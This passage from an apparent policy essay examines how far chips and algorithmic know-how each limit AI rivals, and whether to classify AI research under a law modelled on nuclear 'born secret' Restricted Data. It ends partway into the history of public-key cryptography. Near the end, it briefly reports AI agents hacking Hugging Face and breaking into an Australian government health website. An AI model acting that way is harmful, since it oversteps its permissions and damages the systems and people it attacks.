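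Cunningham and colleagues also give an extreme case, in which ability equals min(*A*, *T*) × *T*. Here *T* is training compute and *A* is the scale up to which the algorithms remain effective. If the leader has *A* = 30 and *T* = 30 and the rival has *A* = 10 and *T* = 3, their abilities are 900 and 9. Giving the rival the leader's algorithms leaves its ability at 9, while giving it the leader's chips instead raises its ability to 300.

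They doubt that the bias towards large scale is inevitable, however. Developers with fast-growing clusters had good reason to look for methods that suit large clusters. A developer that expected to stay short of chips would look for methods that work on small clusters, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. If they are right, the historical record overstates how much a long-term chip shortage would hold a rival back.

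### Whether researchers can replace compute

A rival that cannot obtain the leader's know-how can try to develop its own. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ for this kind of work, with research compute and staff as the two inputs. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For a company that minimises its costs, the CES formula implies:

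ln(*K*/*H*) = σ ln(*w*/*p*) + constant

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute (*K*) and staff (*H*), as the slope of a regression of ln(*K*/*H*) on ln(*w*/*p*), where *w* is the average wage and *p* is the price of compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies in their data used far more of it per employee. The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

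They then allowed for the growth of frontier models. Experiments must be larger to be informative about a larger next model, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments each year. They therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, which is research compute divided by training compute (times a constant). The estimate of σ dropped to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

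The two versions give different results because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell while the price of an experiment rose. Companies bought much more compute as it became cheaper, as one would expect if compute could substitute for staff. Near-frontier experiments became more expensive because frontier models grew faster than compute prices fell. Companies still spent a rising share of their budgets on compute, as one would expect if staff could not replace experiments.

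The data are too weak to decide between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute everywhere, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments identical for every company in every year, so the estimate of −0.10 comes from how headcount moved with prices and training compute. The headcounts also mix researchers with other staff, and many of the wages are estimates from job postings and salary websites.

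The estimates from raw compute also vary considerably. Using only data from 2020 onwards gives 1.49, and calculating compute prices differently gives 0.89, just inside the range for complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

If more engineers can make up for fewer chips in research, a rival with many engineers and few chips can rediscover what the leader withholds, so secrecy gains the leader little time. If they cannot, a chip shortage also slows the rival's own research, which makes outside know-how more valuable to it. Evidence that research depends heavily on chips is therefore also an argument for keeping its results secret.

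*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models how a chip shortage also slows algorithmic progress. In its model, the growth rate of effective compute equals the growth rate of training compute plus λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, where λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put that return at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both grew roughly threefold a year. In this model, a laboratory whose chip supply stopped growing would eventually stop making algorithmic progress too, unless it could learn from others.

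### How much compute an innovation takes

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 pre-training innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it estimates the FLOP used by the experiments in the original paper and the combined speed of the hardware.

Developing the innovations often took little computation. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, mainly because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, though some of these needed many chips for testing. Among the others, the FLOP used rose about 2.5× a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing performance per dollar improves by about 1.3× a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

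Barnett then counted how many innovations would have fit within different compute caps. Capping total operations at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight Nvidia H100s. He concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states. If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow progress.

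This method counts every innovation equally, so ruling out half of them doesn't necessarily mean losing half of the progress. The eight-H100 cap would have allowed the Transformer, which was developed with about 1% of that computing power. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the gains they could reconstruct to the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer.

Other features of the method make innovation appear to need less compute than it does. Barnett counted only the experiments in the paper that introduced an idea, which leaves out failures, earlier work and later tests at scale. He could not include methods that closed laboratories keep secret, and he left out post-training. On the other hand, researchers under a compute cap would probably use their compute more carefully than the researchers he studied did.

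Barnett's low figures are compatible with the large-scale gains that Gundlach and colleagues found. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but its advantage grew with compute. A small laboratory can have the same idea as a large one, but some good ideas may look worse than the old method in a small test. Large laboratories use much of their development compute to find out which ideas work at scale.

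### What laboratories spend on experiments

Final training runs take a minority of development compute. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models took about a tenth of that. The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also guessed that OpenAI spread its research compute costs over two years.

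*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Final runs took 22.6% of MiniMax's $141 million in R&D compute spending and 12.3% of Z.ai's $216 million. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $9 on other development compute, Z.ai $7 and MiniMax $3. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because they use chips less efficiently than final runs do.

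Smaller projects show a similar pattern. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) examined the development of the speech model Moshi and found that final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and stage of training.

The compute used for a model's final training run can also fall while the total used to develop it rises. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 but probably used more to develop it, because projected spending on development compute rose to about $9 billion in 2025. A legal threshold that counts only the final run would miss most of the development compute.

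These figures suggest that know-how can replace a good deal of compute, because a company that learned which experiments had worked, as readers of DeepSeek's publications did, would not have to repeat the ones that failed.

The example above assumed that the rival and the leader split their chips between experiments and training in the same way. If the leader uses a tenth of its development compute for the final run, a rival with a tenth as many chips could match that run's compute by skipping all experiments. If the rival also had the leader's know-how, the two runs would have equal effective compute. In practice the rival would fall short of this, because its engineers would need to run some tests to make the leader's recipe work.

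Actual followers don't seem to get close to it. MiniMax's larger share for final runs fits the idea that followers can skip experiments, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Excluding MiniMax's video model Hailuo, whose training compute is the hardest to estimate, lowers MiniMax's share to about 12% as well. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

### AI systems that do research

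AI systems now do part of the research themselves, so chips can supply research labour as well as run experiments and train models. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as *H* + *AK*/*c*, where *H* is human staff, *A* is algorithmic efficiency, *K* is the compute available for running AI researchers and *c* is the compute needed per AI researcher. A rival with a tenth of the leader's chips and a third of its efficiency could run only 1/30 as many AI researchers. Obtaining the leader's know-how would triple that number, as well as improving the rival's training. Automation therefore makes both chips and know-how more valuable.

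Some laboratories have begun to shift compute toward internal coding systems. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute going to these systems had risen 100-fold in six months. The statement, as they quote it, doesn't include the share itself, which they think is still small compared with staff and experiments.

If automated research became productive enough, algorithms could keep improving ever faster with no additional chips or people, and controls on chip sales would matter much less. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their model it occurs when:

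return to research × gain in research effort per unit of ability × gain in ability per unit of efficiency > 1

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, as above. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and put the last term at 6.5. Each additional point on the index would then have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate the actual gain per point, they compare two Anthropic models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff reported a productivity gain of about 4× from using Claude. That works out to 9% per point, below the required 15%, and they think the 4× figure is very likely too high.

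Their conclusion that AI research isn't yet self-sustaining depends on algorithmic efficiency tripling each year. If efficiency instead rises tenfold a year, as in Ho's estimate, while research inputs still triple, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, below the reported 9%. The calculation is more useful for identifying which numbers matter than for determining whether AI research is self-sustaining.

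Cunningham and colleagues describe more direct evidence from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR had an AI agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agent's results come from a single run on one task. If they hold more widely, a leader would gain little from running such agents on many more chips, but a rival could also afford to spend a few thousand dollars on them. Keeping such easily found improvements secret would therefore delay rivals very little.

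Agents probably help most where results take little compute to check, such as making a finished model run faster. Checking a new architecture whose benefits appear only at large scale takes a lot of compute, and an agent needs the same large test runs as a human researcher. Gains from the easier parts are also limited. If two necessary processes each use half of the compute, eliminating the compute used by one only doubles overall efficiency. Automation is therefore likely to make small optimisations less dependent on compute, while the scale-dependent advances that have mattered most remain as dependent on it or become more so.

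*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* suggests another reason why some know-how is worth more than the rest. It separates two effects of better technology. Higher efficiency lets a laboratory do more AI research work per chip, while higher capability reduces the share of research tasks that only humans can do. The paper treats research tasks as complements, so running more copies of the same AI system eventually leaves the laboratory waiting for its human staff. A rival short of skilled researchers might then gain more from a more capable model than from a technique that makes its existing model more efficient. However, the paper's analysis leaves out the compute that experiments need.

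Better data could settle some of these questions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how companies divide their compute between pre-training, post-training, experiments, internal AI agents and customers. It rates this moderately to highly feasible because companies probably already track their compute closely, although the categories would have to be agreed on. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the even easier step of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

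## Nuclear Restricted Data and the proposal to classify AI research

If a rival can save much of its development compute by learning which experiments worked, a government may want to make their results secret by law. The United States has done this in one field since 1946. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out from library books. The Act calls this information Restricted Data, and lawyers often describe it as "born secret". Some researchers now propose a similar law for AI.

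### Physicists and spies, 1939 to 1949

Physicists began keeping nuclear results secret before any government asked them to. When news of fission, the splitting of uranium atoms, came out of Germany in early 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared a German bomb and urged colleagues not to publish. His first attempt needed everyone to agree, and it failed when Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. In April 1939 the group published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which suggested that a chain reaction was possible.

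Szilard had more success in 1940, when he withheld one of his own papers in February and others followed. Mark and Scher (2025) recount the episode in *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts would treat limits on AI research. They draw on a history by Arvin Quist of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The most important withheld paper reported how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, and indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be excellent for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists got similar measurements wrong and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

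This is probably the best example of scientists slowing a rival by keeping quiet. But the Germans could measure carbon themselves, so secrecy helped mainly by leaving their mistake uncorrected. Quist claims only that the German programme might have gone quite differently.

Withholding research can also lead rivals to suspect a secret project. In *Secrets*, the physicist Jeremy Bernstein describes how Glenn Seaborg's group in California submitted two letters to the *Physical Review* after plutonium was discovered there in December 1940. The details were not published until after the war. By 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov had noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

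The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, replaced voluntary silence with guarded sites and security checks. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the government published part of what it knew in an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The project's leaders let Smyth include facts that readers needed to understand the project, facts that scientists already knew or could deduce, and facts of no use for making bombs. That October, President Truman told Congress that the essential theoretical knowledge was already widely known.

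Congress nevertheless chose strict secrecy, largely because of Soviet spying. Senator Brien McMahon's atomic energy bill of December 1945 originally favoured open research, and many scientists supported it. In February 1946 the press reported the defection of Igor Gouzenko, a Soviet embassy clerk in Canada, and the arrest of 22 people. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, privately told senators that the British physicist Alan Nunn May had passed information to Soviet agents. The bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information", and Truman signed the Act that summer.

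The law came too late to protect the first bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, had already described the plutonium bomb to Soviet intelligence, and the Soviet Union tested a close copy on 29 August 1949. David Holloway, a historian of the Soviet programme, thought that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so espionage probably saved it two or three years. Fuchs had official access to the work he passed on, so a ban on publication would not have stopped him.

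### How Restricted Data works

The 1946 Act carried over the Manhattan Project's "comprehensive, rigid controls", as Quist puts it in *Security Classification of Information*. The definition in the 1954 Act, which replaced it, covers all data on three subjects:

- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

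Data leave the category only when the government declassifies or removes them. Congress added the word "design" in 1954.

Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret by statute until an official releases it. McMahon presented this as a safeguard. The Atomic Energy Commission, whose classification work the Department of Energy later took over, could remove facts from the category but not add new subjects to it. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Restricted Data* (2021), suggests that the drafters did not foresee how literally later officials would read the words "all data".

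That reading applies to people with no connection to the government. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public sources. The government classified his work, as Zhang and Henderson recount in *AI "Born Secret"?*.

Anyone who wants access to Restricted Data needs a Department of Energy clearance at the Q or L level. A person who passes the data on with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can be imprisoned for life, and until 1969 could be executed. The penalties are lower for someone who passes it on without that intent but with reason to believe it will have either effect. The Attorney General can ask a court to stop anyone who is about to violate the Atomic Energy Act.

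The 1954 Act made it easier to release Restricted Data. It let private companies see the data to build a nuclear power industry, and it allowed declassification when publication posed no "undue risk" to the common defence. The Department of Energy keeps a running list of its declassification decisions. The U.S. Code also lets officials return some information on weapon design to the Restricted Data category when national security requires it.

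Some nuclear research is not secret from birth. Researchers may work openly on new ways to separate uranium isotopes until a method shows a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities of weapons material, a stage Quist calls "adolescence". This exception does not cover the two established methods, gaseous diffusion and the gas centrifuge.

The law burdened open science from the start. Declassifications were rare in the early years, and researchers often could not tell what they were allowed to discuss. Critics urged the Commission to publish detailed lists of information the category did not cover. In 1950, after the Commission objected to an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, *Scientific American* changed it and burned 3,000 printed copies. Secrecy could also mislead the public. When the Soviet Union tested a new weapon in August 1953, newspapers called it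 a hydrogen bomb. American scientists knew it was only an enhanced fission bomb but were not free to say so.

### The *Progressive* case

Only one court has ruled directly on whether the government can use the born-secret rule to stop a publication. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned the freelance journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland and his editors believed that this secrecy was stifling public debate about the weapons.

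Morland had an economics degree, five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry, and no security clearance. Over six months he visited weapons plants and interviewed government employees, usually telling them who he was and what he was doing. He worked out the basic two-stage principle of the hydrogen bomb, which Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had devised in 1951. George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, received a draft, failed to talk the magazine out of publishing it, and sent it to the Department of Energy. When the editors sent the department a final version for comment in March 1979, officials told them it contained Restricted Data.

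The government went to court, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication, saying that he would think "long and hard" before giving the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin, the Ugandan dictator. His order was a prior restraint, which forbids speech before it takes place. American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment right to free speech. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop *The New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not shown that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

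Government lawyers argued that it made no difference whether Morland had used public sources, because the information was born secret. They said the article was dangerous because it combined concepts that no one had published together. The magazine replied that the Act did not cover public information. It also argued that the Act did not authorise prior restraint, and would be unconstitutional if it did. Theodore Postol, who worked at Argonne National Laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive the article's contents from Teller's entry in the *Encyclopedia Americana*. Bethe supported the government, while Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, disputed its technical claims.

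The government claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of other countries getting hydrogen bombs, or getting them sooner. Warren still found that the case met the Pentagon Papers standard and issued a preliminary injunction in late March. He reasoned that a mistake in the magazine's favour could lead to nuclear annihilation, which would make the right to publish meaningless.

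The secret got out while the injunction was in force. Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, found a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said that it had declassified the report by mistake, and Warren agreed that the mistake did not make the contents public. Scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to a senator that the government's court statements had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it in full in June. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear information as a hobby, then wrote to another senator with a design of his own. *The Madison Press Connection* published that letter on 16 September.

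The government then dropped the case because there was no longer a secret to protect. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue. No appeals court ruled on the injunction, and the Justice Department announced in 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone involved. The law therefore remains in force but largely untested, and Secrecy News (2021) calls the policy behind it "constitutionally questionable".

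The injunction delayed the magazine by about six months, but the lawsuit drew attention to the subject and helped confirm the design. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* raises the possibility that the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. An agency that ordered an AI laboratory to withdraw a paper would run a similar risk, because rivals would learn from the order that the method was worth having. Other companies got a comparable hint from OpenAI's o1, which showed that reinforcement learning for reasoning worked.

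### What slowed the spread of nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and there is no widely reported case of any other group having one. Mark and Scher suggest that secrecy may have indirectly contributed to this. Other explanations are the scarcity of fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the explosion) and the practical skill needed to design and build the bombs.

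The evidence that secrecy works on its own is weak. In 1964 the Livermore laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. They needed clearances, because whatever they devised would be Restricted Data. By 1967 they had a credible design, though nobody built it. World History Encyclopedia's review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data* describes it as largely a record of failures. Soviet agents got inside the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein also questions whether a state can keep facts of physics secret, because he thinks any organisation that can afford a nuclear programme can eventually discover them.

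Fissile material was much harder to get. The Manhattan Project spent over four fifths of its money on plants to produce it and only about 4% on the Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs. Holloway concluded that the supply of uranium was the main factor determining when the Soviet Union could test. In Mark and Scher's words, "atomic weapons required infrastructure", and the materials are still largely unavailable to the public.

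Tacit knowledge explains some of the rest. Sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapon designers for a 1995 article on the possible "uninvention" of nuclear weapons. The designers described relying on judgement built up over years of working with colleagues and seeing tests, for example when deciding how far to trust a computer simulation. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that such skill could die out if nobody practised it. They also found that countries with information about earlier bombs still had to redo much of the work. Those countries eventually succeeded, which suggests that missing skill delays a determined government but doesn't stop it.

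Leaked know-how can weaken controls on material. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took gas centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and they helped Pakistan enrich uranium. The designs did more harm than an outline of a bomb would have, because they made the scarce ingredient easier to produce. Algorithmic know-how is similar because it reduces the number of chips a developer needs. This comparison supports guarding efficiency techniques better than the usual comparison between AI and the bomb.

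### Who proposes to classify AI research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for protecting AI know-how in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series published in June 2024. He wrote that the laboratories' algorithmic secrets could be worth as much as having a cluster 10 or 100 times larger, and that the companies were guarding them poorly. He cited the withheld graphite measurements as a precedent. He also expected the US government to be running an AI project by 2027 or 2028, with the core researchers in a secure facility. He focused on security inside the laboratories and a state-run project, and did not set out a law against publication.

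If algorithms improve 3× to 10× a year, his 10× is plausible for a rival one to two years behind, but 100× would require a lag of two to four years.

Mark and Scher come closer to proposing a statute. They say they don't specifically endorse giving priority to classifying AI research, but they call it a sound policy and present the Atomic Energy Act as a "ready precedent". Their scheme would let agencies classify certain research even when private companies or universities had done it, with penalties for publishing it like those for publishing other classified information. They would pair this with a licensing system for releasing models. Their aims are to prevent misuse by terrorists or criminals, prevent the development of AI that nobody can control, and keep a lead over rival countries.

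The idea has few detailed advocates, and researchers at MIRI, where Scher works, wrote much of this literature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI research agenda, says governments and developers may need to restrict publication of high-risk algorithmic secrets, and lists the born-secret doctrine among the precedents to study. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites the 1946 Act as a precedent for restricting research by treaty.

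Other people have called for a Manhattan Project without calling for its secrecy. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) reports that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" advanced AI. Energy Secretary Chris Wright described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. The Genesis Mission, a federal programme launched that November to speed up science with AI, has also been compared to the Manhattan Project, but it is not being run like a secret weapons project. According to CoinGeek's *US taps Japan for $1B AI supremacy mission*, Japan is paying half of the mission's $1 billion budget and lending researchers.

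Members of Congress have also borrowed from nuclear law. In 2026, Representatives Celeste Maloy and Sara Jacobs introduced the ATOMIC Act, which would have national laboratories test large AI models for nuclear risks (Deseret News, 2026). The bill would count a model's production of Restricted Data as an "AI nuclear incident". It would protect nuclear secrets from AI but, as reported, would not classify AI research.

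In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed banning superintelligence and pausing development of the most advanced AI, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The penalty is similar to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons (Global News, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*). Representative Ro Khanna called for an agency like those that regulate nuclear energy and aircraft (Hindustan Times, *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*). These reports describe limits on what developers may build or release, and none mentions classifying research papers.

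The existing Act may already apply to some AI systems. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled the explanation from public sources. If users can extract such information from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be born secret, since the developer cannot control how people use a downloaded copy. A developer that had publicly warned of nuclear risks might also find it hard to deny that it had reason to expect harm. But the Act applies to these models only because of the nuclear information in them, so it does not cover a better training method that contains no such information.

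### Objections and replies

Critics of the comparison often point out that AI has no equivalent of fissile material. Mark and Scher would answer that chips are the equivalent, and that algorithmic advances correspond to nuclear science. But they accept that the barriers to developing AI are much lower than those to building a bomb, and that future developers may not need huge data centres. Someone who knows how to design a bomb still has to obtain uranium, while someone who has read DeepSeek's papers needs chips, which companies sell for many ordinary purposes. The number of chips required for a given ability also falls every year.

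This makes secrecy more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons, because fewer other barriers remain if it fails. It also makes secrecy harder to maintain, because more groups can discover the same thing. Which effect is larger depends on the technique. Few groups could discover or use a method that works only with tens of thousands of chips, so a government might keep it secret for some time. But chip controls already partly limit who can do either.

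Most frontier AI research takes place inside private companies that sell products. In 1946 nearly all American nuclear work belonged to the government, so it could set up a monopoly on the information fairly easily. Gibbons also points out that AI can do harm after release, when many people use a model for their own ends, whereas a head of state decides whether to launch a nuclear weapon. A government can keep a bomb design secret indefinitely without losing revenue, but a company earns its money by letting people use its models.

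Classification and commerce can coexist, however. The 1954 Act brought private companies into a secret field, and AI laboratories already withhold many methods for business reasons. For those laboratories, a statute would mostly add government penalties to secrecy they have already chosen. It would be a greater burden on companies that want to publish, and most of all on universities, which depend on publishing.

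Nuclear physics was also largely public before 1940, so new AI results could still be kept secret even though much AI research is already available. But the body of published AI research is very large, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, which an American statute would not bind, are adding to it. The *Progressive* case also suggests that a government that tries to suppress information already in public sources may fail to keep it secret and lose the lawsuit as well.

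AI secrets would probably lose their value sooner than nuclear ones. In 1979 the government was still willing to sue to keep the 1951 hydrogen bomb principle secret. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a method that halves the compute needed is worth about eight months of ordinary progress, or less than four months if efficiency grows tenfold every year. Advocates could reply that they only want a delay of some months, but that wouldn't require permanent secrecy, and a law that ended secrecy after a year or two would harm science much less.

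The field also depends heavily on foreign researchers. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked AI talent, found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Security clearances normally go only to US citizens. Strict classification could therefore exclude a large share of the people doing the work, and some of them would continue it elsewhere. In 1950 the government revoked the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at Caltech, who returned to China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

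In the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the Army cleared immigrants individually because it needed them. They included Szilard, Bethe and Enrico Fermi, who built the project's first reactor and remained an Italian citizen until 1944. Fuchs's spying shows the risk of this approach, although some of the project's American-born employees also spied. An AI statute could allow similar exceptions, but officials would have to check thousands of people at several companies, and most of them could find well-paid work abroad while they waited.

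Free speech is the most serious legal obstacle in the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write for other people to read, but not weights, which instruct a machine. They expect courts to treat a classification scheme as a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Licensing the release of models would be easier to defend, because courts accept some licensing schemes with clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review.

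Mark and Scher observed in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. A government lawyer would have more evidence to present in 2026. Hindustan Times reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in hacking the AI company Hugging Face, and Global News describes another OpenAI agent breaking into an Australian government health website. But a judge would have to decide whether publishing a particular paper on training efficiency would cause immediate harm, and these incidents show only what some AI systems can do.

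Enforcement would be difficult even if the courts accepted the law. Prosecutors who charge someone with leaking a secret may have to reveal more of it at trial, so officials often settle for internal discipline. The government also tends to use the Espionage Act when a leak includes Restricted Data. Mark and Scher give the example of Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008 for passing documents, some of them on nuclear weapons, to an Israeli agent. To show how quickly files can spread online, they also cite Jack Teixeira, whose leak of Top Secret military assessments on the chat service Discord became public in 2023.

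Zhang and Henderson doubt that information is the right thing to control at all. They suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, governments should perhaps focus on steps that come after the spread of information. For nuclear weapons that mostly means guarding fissile material, and for AI it could mean controlling chips.

### What an AI statute would have to define

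Mark and Scher argue that no agency currently has authority to classify AI research, and that courts would require Congress to grant it clearly. A statute modelled on the Atomic Energy Act would have to settle at least the following points.

| Element | Atomic Energy Act | Question for an AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Atomic weapons, special nuclear material and the energy it produces | Which methods and findings count? |
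| Start of secrecy | Creation, with a later point for some isotope research | Creation, or a test that shows a large gain? |
| Release | The Department of Energy decides, using the "undue risk" test | Which agency decides, and does secrecy expire? |
| Access | People with a Q or L clearance | How do companies keep their foreign staff? |
| Offence | Disclosure with intent to injure, or reason to expect injury | Does submitting an ordinary paper count? |
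| Published information | Covered, on the government's reading | Covered or exempt? |

In a classification rule for AI research, the subject would be the hardest thing to define. Atomic weapons and enriched uranium are physical things, and a physicist usually knows whether a result concerns them. An efficient training method, by contrast, may be a few lines of code with many harmless uses, such as cheaper translation software or smaller models for hospitals. A rule covering all "artificial intelligence" would make much of computer science secret.

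Congress could instead define restricted AI research by its results. For example, the law could cover any method that had halved compute needs in a training run larger than 10²³ FLOP. Researchers would then know when they had crossed the line, much as isotope researchers do, and most universities would never come close to it. But this law would have missed the Transformer, whose inventors used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 2,500 times less than that threshold. Removing the size requirement would cover the Transformer, but also many small experiments whose gains disappear at larger scale.

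The statute would also have to cover research done by AI systems. If such research were classified from the moment of its creation, a coding agent that found a faster training method would put classified information in its logs before anyone had read them. Every company that used such agents would then need secure systems for ordinary engineering work.

Keeping the definition current would be another problem. The normal federal process can include a 90-day White House review, a 60-day public comment period and another 90-day review, for a total of 240 days, not counting drafting. In that time, the compute needed for a given capability would halve if algorithmic efficiency improved 3× a year, and fall by a factor of about 4.5 if it improved 10× a year. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. The Atomic Energy Act partly avoids the problem by putting the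 definition in the statute, which works because the physics of a bomb changes little from year to year.

Congress would also have to decide whether to exempt information that is already public. Without an exemption, the law could make it an offence to teach from existing papers. But an exemption would let everyone in the United States discuss a method after a single publication abroad, and an American author could try to evade the law by arranging one.

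## Cryptography: government attempts to control published mathematics

Building a bomb from a design takes fissile material, but anyone who knows how a cipher works can use it with just a computer. Cryptography, the study of secret writing, therefore shows how well governments can control knowledge that can be used without rare materials. The United States tried for more than 20 years to slow the spread of strong ciphers, and Britain kept one of the field's most important discoveries secret.

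### One discovery, made twice

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret key, and armies had to distribute and guard large numbers of these keys. Public-key cryptography removes that step by using two keys. The recipient gives out one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps the decryption key secret.

James Ellis worked for CESG, the branch of the British intelligence agency GCHQ that protected government communications. Like his colleagues, he had thought that secure communication required a shared secret. Ellis wrote in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that a wartime Bell Telephone report changed his mind. It described a telephone line on which the listener adds noise to hide the speaker's voice and then subtracts it, knowing exactly what he added. Ellis realised that a recipient could likewise take part in the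 encryption. In January 1970 he wrote an internal paper proving that ordinary encryption could work this way, but the proof relied on impossibly large look-up tables.

Clifford Cocks, a colleague, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient picks two large prime numbers, *P* and *Q*, and gives out only their product, *N*. The sender encrypts the message *M* as

*C* = *M*ᴺ mod *N*

where "mod *N*" means the remainder after division by *N*. With *P* = 3 and *Q* = 11, *N* is 33 and the message 7 becomes 13. The recipient, who knows the primes, can work out that 13⁷ leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11, and that 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 33 with both remainders is 7. An eavesdropper would have to split *N* into its primes, which is trivial for 33 but impractical if the primes are large enough.

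Malcolm Williamson, also at CESG, devised a way for two people to create a shared key in public. Both know a base *x* and a modulus *q*. One picks a secret number *a* and sends *x*ᵃ mod *q*, and the other picks *b* and sends *x*ᵇ mod *q*. Each raises the number they receive to their own secret power, so both arrive at *x*ᵃᵇ mod *q*.

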